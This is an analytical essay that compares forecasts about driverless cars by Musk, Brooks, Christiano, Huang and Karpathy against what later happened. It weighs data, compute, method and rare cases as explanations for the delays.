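Musk's reasons for expecting self-driving cars have changed more slowly than his predicted dates. In 2016 Tesla based its case mainly on recorded miles. In a plan quoted by Inverse, the company estimated that worldwide approval would require about 6 billion miles, and its fleet was then recording about 3 million a day. At that rate, reaching the total would take 2,000 days, or until early 2022. To finish by the end of 2017, the fleet would have had to average about 11 million miles a day.

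In April 2019 Musk's argument also came to rely on a new chip. Smart Cities Dive reported that he rated real-world driving data above lidar, and Tesla announced that every car it was building had the hardware for full self-driving. "The fleet wakes up with an over the air update," he said, according to The Truth About Cars' *Horses and Guinea Pigs* (2019). The hardware claim was his most testable, and it failed, because those cars have the HW3 computer that Musk now says can't drive unsupervised. Tesla had 1,958 robotaxis registered in Texas, its main market, in December 2026.

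By January 2025, training compute had become part of the case for Musk's forecasts. Fortune (2025) credited Tesla's Cortex training cluster with significant advances when Musk promised the Austin service, and this time he was only about seven months late. But Tesla had also switched to an end-to-end network by then, so we can't tell from his better forecast whether the computing or the method was responsible.

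Musk's latest forecast is that Tesla's unsupervised self-driving will work everywhere in 2027. He is "99% confident" of this, but Ehsan (2026) notes in *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere* that he grew cautious minutes later when a shareholder asked about owning a Cybercab. trend.at's *Tesla sollen laut Musk 2027 weltweit autonom fahren können* (2026) reports that he also said availability will depend on regulators. This makes the forecast hard to check, because outsiders can't easily tell whether the software works in a country that doesn't allow it.

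### Brooks on rare cases and slow deployment

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has founded six companies, published his own dated forecasts on 1 January 2018 and has scored them every year since. *My Dated Predictions* (Brooks, 2018) starts from the observation that people underestimate how long a technology takes to spread after a successful demonstration. Brooks was sceptical about self-driving cars because of rare cases and unexpected consequences, which he had written about in 2017 (Brooks, 2023).

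His forecasts say that something will happen no earlier than a given year:

| Driverless taxis in | Not before | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| One major US city, with fixed stops and limited hours | 2021 | Waymo opened rides in the suburbs of Phoenix in late 2020 |
| Ten major US cities | 2025 | Waymo served five at the end of 2025 |
| 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Waymo served 13 or 15 areas in late 2026 |
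| One major US city, with pick-up and drop-off anywhere | 2032 | Waymo offered something close to this in San Francisco by the end of 2024 |

Brooks's forecasts were much more accurate than those of the industry's executives. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) lists 20 predictions by executives from 2017. Eighteen had come due, and Brooks counts none as fulfilled.

His reasoning also fits a failure in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's software can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but it sometimes sends a remote worker a request for confirmation. The cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals, the requests piled up, and waiting cars blocked intersections. A faster on-board computer would have shortened the queue only if better software had also made the requests unnecessary.

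Brooks met a rarer case outside his own house. A delivery truck stood on a steep, narrow street with a long load sticking out of the back, and an empty Waymo tried three times to squeeze past. Brooks got the Waymo to reverse by walking straight at it. He thinks a human driver would have understood at once that the truck was going to leave uphill, and would have turned round.

But Brooks's 2032 forecast was eight years too pessimistic about San Francisco, if Waymo's service there counts. He says it doesn't quite count, because remote staff help the cars. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026), he now allows remote help for his 50-city forecast. He left the 2032 forecast open, although allowing remote help there too would make it clearly wrong.

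He also misjudged Tesla. In January 2026 he called its purpose-built robotaxi, the Cybercab, "years away from any realistic deployment." It began carrying passengers in Austin eight months later, and by December Texas had registered 1,224 Cybercabs.

### Christiano's bets

In early 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thought there was a 60% chance that people in ten US cities would be able to hail a self-driving car by July 2023. He made about a dozen bets on this at even odds, because almost everyone he asked disagreed with him, and he lost them.

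In *self driving car bets*, Christiano (2023) says he had spent only 10 to 20 hours on the subject. He argued that seven years is a long time and that people are too sure that current limitations will last. His argument didn't depend on any particular sensor, network or amount of computing. In hindsight he would have given a probability of 30–40%, but he thinks 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%. Above all, he had underestimated the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough", which is hard to judge from academic benchmarks.

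A reader asked whether he would take the same bet again for July 2028, and he said yes. His new median for reaching ten of the 50 largest US cities was two and a half years, or about January 2026. That happened by 9 November 2026 at the latest, so he was right about 2028. By then, Waymo was serving Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, and Tesla was running cars without monitors in Dallas, Fort Worth, Houston, San Antonio and Miami. His median was therefore at most ten months early.

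### How much a missed date proves

Christiano's dozen lost bets all concerned one event, so together they provide no more evidence than a single bet would. Suppose an observer starts out thinking that two forecasters are equally likely to be right, one who gives the event a 60% chance and one who gives it 10%. The chance that the event doesn't happen is 40% if the first is right and 90% if the second is. After seeing that it didn't happen, the observer should favor the second forecaster by odds of 90 to 40, which is a 69% chance of having been right.

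Any delay hurts Musk's record and helps Brooks's, because Musk predicts that something will happen by a date and Brooks predicts that it won't happen before one. The pandemic, which Christiano mentions as a major setback for ride-hailing, therefore helped Brooks's record, although it had nothing to do with the rare cases in his theory.

Until 2025, those who pointed to rare cases and slow deployment predicted events better than those who pointed to cameras, data and chips. In 2019, The Christian Science Monitor's *Musk plans to roll out fully self-driving Tesla next year* reported that many experts expected widespread use to take a decade or more, which still looks reasonable. Musk missed his dates, but his method may still work. Tesla's cars now carry passengers without lidar or human safety monitors, though nobody yet has enough data to say how safe they are.

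This evidence does little to distinguish the compute-only account from the enabling-advances account, because engineers might overcome rare cases with larger networks, better simulators or extra sensors. The forecasts mainly count against a narrower belief, common around 2016 to 2019, that the computers and methods of the time were already nearly good enough for self-driving cars.

### Would a company that started three years ago be level?

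Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, divided self-driving into four eras in a January 2026 podcast interview, No Priors' *NVIDIA’s Jensen Huang on Reasoning Models, Robotics, and Refuting the “AI Bubble” Narrative* (2026). In the first, cars relied on smart sensors, hand-written algorithms and extensive mapping, and drove as if on "digital rails". In the second, developers applied deep learning to separate modules for perception, world modelling and planning, but the resulting systems were brittle. The third is the present era of end-to-end models. He said the fourth will add reasoning, so that a car can break an unfamiliar situation down into familiar ones.

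Huang said that if the work had begun only three years ago, it would "probably be exactly the same place." He added that he had been working on self-driving for ten years and didn't mind.

If Huang is right, the maps and rules of the first two eras contributed little, and a general method that arrived late contributed a great deal. That would weaken the case for crediting lidar and HD maps. It would also weaken the strong compute-only account, because Huang says the old methods were a dead end however much computing they received. The weak compute-only account could still be true, since cheap computing may have made the general method inevitable.

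Huang's remark could apply to a single company or to the whole industry, though. It is plausible for a single company that started in 2023, which could use transformers, public datasets, driving simulators and cheap lidar that others had spent years developing. It is much less plausible for the whole industry, because most of those wouldn't have existed in their present form if everyone had started in 2023.

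The end-to-end idea wasn't new three years ago either. Nvidia's engineers had trained an end-to-end steering network by 2016, but it couldn't control speed or make turns. Something else had to change, and the candidates include architecture, data and computing power. A member of an online forum had outstanding bets that cars would match human drivers once companies moved to more end-to-end training. Waymo's early record counts against treating that shift as a strict requirement, because its first driverless rides came before much of its move to larger models.

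One of the podcast's hosts objected that the companies seen as winning, Waymo and Tesla, are mostly incumbents that needed a lot of time and capital. In 2019, Musk had used the same three-year figure to reach the opposite conclusion. According to CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autonomy Day Video & Dozens Of Quotes* (2019), he guessed that a very good newcomer would need three years to match what Tesla had that day, and that Tesla would be well ahead by then.

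#### Wayve and Tesla's fresh start

Wayve is a useful test because it committed to learned driving from the start. It began in 2017, eight years after Google. The following year, its engineers used reinforcement learning to teach a car with a single camera to follow a lane within a day. More recently, it completed supervised drives through 90 cities.

That is fast progress towards driving in unfamiliar places, which Google's early cars couldn't do without maps. But the drives were supervised, so they don't show that Wayve has caught up with Waymo. Wayve also used methods that others had invented. Pomerleau had trained a network to steer from camera images in the 1980s, researchers elsewhere developed convolutional networks and deep reinforcement learning, and the transformer came from Google. Wayve's experience therefore supports a modest version of Huang's claim, in which a late starter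 can skip hand-written rules by building on other people's inventions.

Tesla comes closer to Huang's three years. Two years after switching to an end-to-end network, it was offering rides without a monitor. Its old planning code apparently contributed little. But Tesla kept its cars, cameras, recordings and system for finding difficult examples in the fleet, so it did not start from nothing.

### Karpathy's nines

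Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's AI work from 2017 to 2022, explained the delay differently in an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. The essay *Self-driving cars aren’t nearly a solved problem* quotes him at length. In about 2014, Karpathy had an essentially perfect ride in a Waymo and thought the product was close. He describes what followed as a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has one nine, one that works 99% of the time has two, and "every single nine is the same amount of work." He says the team got through two or three nines in his five years at Tesla.

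The number of nines is −log₁₀ of the failure rate, so each extra nine divides failures by ten. Karpathy didn't say what he was counting. Suppose it is five-mile trips, and a failure is a mistake that would cause a crash. Two or three nines in five years means between 1.7 and 2.5 years for each:

| Trips without a failure | Miles between failures | Years after the first nine, at Tesla's pace |
|---|---|---|
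| 90% | 50 | 0 |
| 99% | 500 | 1.7–2.5 |
| 99.9% | 5,000 | 3.3–5 |
| 99.99% | 50,000 | 5–7.5 |
| 99.999% | 500,000 | 6.7–10 |

The last row is close to the American average for police-reported crashes. A car in the top row would give nine out of ten passengers a perfect ride, which is why Karpathy learned so little from his experience in 2014. If Waymo had one nine at that time, the same pace would have brought it to human level between 2021 and 2024. Waymo opened to the public in 2020, so the estimate is at least roughly right.

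#### What kind of work?

Whether Karpathy's account favours computing power depends on what he means by "work". He talks about iteration and "pockets of behavior that need patching", which sounds like work done by engineers.

The constant effort could also mean driving. In the example by Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz, eliminating the first 900 of 1,000 rare situations takes about 6.3 years. Eliminating 90 of the remaining 100 adds the next nine and takes about 6.2 years, because each remaining situation is as rare as before. The second nine therefore needs a tenth as many repairs as the first but almost as many miles. On this model, the constant effort is waiting for failures to occur, and a company could halve the wait by doubling its fleet or shorten it by finding the failures in a simulator.

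If failures fell in inverse proportion to the square root of training compute, each additional nine of reliability would require a hundred times as much compute as the one before. The work per nine would be constant only in the sense that, if available compute grew by a steady percentage each year, each hundredfold increase would take the same amount of time. Karpathy's observation therefore fits both a team that fixes problems at a steady rate and one whose computing power keeps multiplying.

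Engineers at Waymo also emphasise rare events. In a 2021 talk quoted in the same essay, Anguelov said that making machine learning reliable in cases with almost no examples was "an open research problem", and that Waymo therefore adds expert knowledge. Vanhoucke said in a later interview that Waymo encounters a once-in-a-lifetime event every week or month. If a lifetime of driving is about 800,000 miles, Waymo's 17 million miles a month in early 2026 would bring such an event about every day and a half. A large fleet finds its rare failures sooner, but must also be able to handle them more often.

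Huang's figures fit Karpathy's account better than Huang's remark about three years does. He told No Priors that core AI technology might reach 99%, and that a specialist company would then have to take it to 99.9999%. The general method would supply two of those six nines and specialised work the other four, so if every nine takes equal effort, the general method accounts for only a third of the effort.

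### Are 10^14 operations a second enough?

In an online dispute about human-level AI, an essayist estimated that the human brain does the equivalent of 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second. A critic replied that driving probably uses more than 1% of the brain, since dangerous moments use the whole visual system. On the essayist's figures, a car would then need at least 10^18 operations a second, about 10,000 times the roughly 10^14 at which Tesla's HW3 computer is rated. Yet cars were beginning to drive on such computers, so the critic thought the essayist's method would have produced a bad forecast. If the critic is right, adequate hardware was available for years before cars drove well, and software was the limit.

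The essayist answered that 10^14 had always been marginal. Allowing for uncertainty, the estimate for driving ran from 10^14 to 10^23, so the cars were at the bottom of the range. For more than a decade that amount had not been enough, and the cars still needed far more practice than people do. The essayist didn't expect a Waymo to cope well in a new city, let alone a new country.

This defence is weak, because a range of nine orders of magnitude is compatible with almost any outcome. Estimates of the brain's computing power don't help much either. Moravec put a whole human mind at about 10^14 instructions a second, a million times lower than the essayist's lowest figure, and by that estimate a 2019 Tesla should have been able to hold a conversation.

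The essayist also argued, more convincingly, that training can partly replace on-board compute. Perhaps 10^14 is enough only after millions of miles on the road and billions in simulation, and 10^12 might be enough with still more practice. The small self-play planner that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained fits that idea, although it didn't have to interpret camera images.

Judging by the cars, the answer seems to depend on system design. Waymo has since spread to more than a dozen areas, so the essayist's doubts about new cities look too strong, but it maps each area first. HW3 has the rated speed but has not been enough for Tesla's camera-only design, partly because its memory is slow. Neither side considered memory or how much computation lidar and maps save.

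### Interest and hindsight

Most of these witnesses have something to sell. Huang's company supplies the chips that others use to train end-to-end models, and it has its own driving software. In its ten lessons, Waymo recommends the sensors and safety checks that it already has. Musk's forecasts support the prices of Tesla's shares and software.

A statement deserves more weight when it goes against the speaker's interest. Karpathy favours Tesla's strategy, which he helped to build, and has called it more scalable than Waymo's. His remark that self-driving is "nowhere near done" is therefore more persuasive than his preference for Tesla. Huang told No Priors that transistors now improve slowly and that the gains in AI computing come from algorithms. This is surprising from a chipmaker, but it also supported his argument that customers should buy Nvidia's flexible chips instead of more specialised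 ones.

Brooks's company makes warehouse robots that navigate with cameras alone, so he has no commercial reason to prefer Waymo's lidar to Tesla's cameras. But the robots also work without remote staff, and he has a commercial interest in comparing them favourably with Waymo's cars on that point, as he does.

Hindsight affects even careful witnesses. Huang set the boundaries of his eras after learning which methods had lasted, and Christiano chose his revised estimate of 30–40% after losing. The essay that quotes Karpathy concluded in late 2025 that Tesla's approach had not worked, months before Tesla began public rides without monitors.

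The best testimony may be what engineers said in private at the time. When Christiano was making his bets, he spoke to three people who worked on self-driving cars, and they told him that even a 50% chance of self-driving cars in ten cities by 2023 seemed crazy. A year later, executives in their industry were publicly promising driverless cars within a few years. Waymo was just as optimistic in its orders. In 2018 it announced deals for up to 82,000 Jaguars and Chryslers, but eight years later it had about 4,000 cars.
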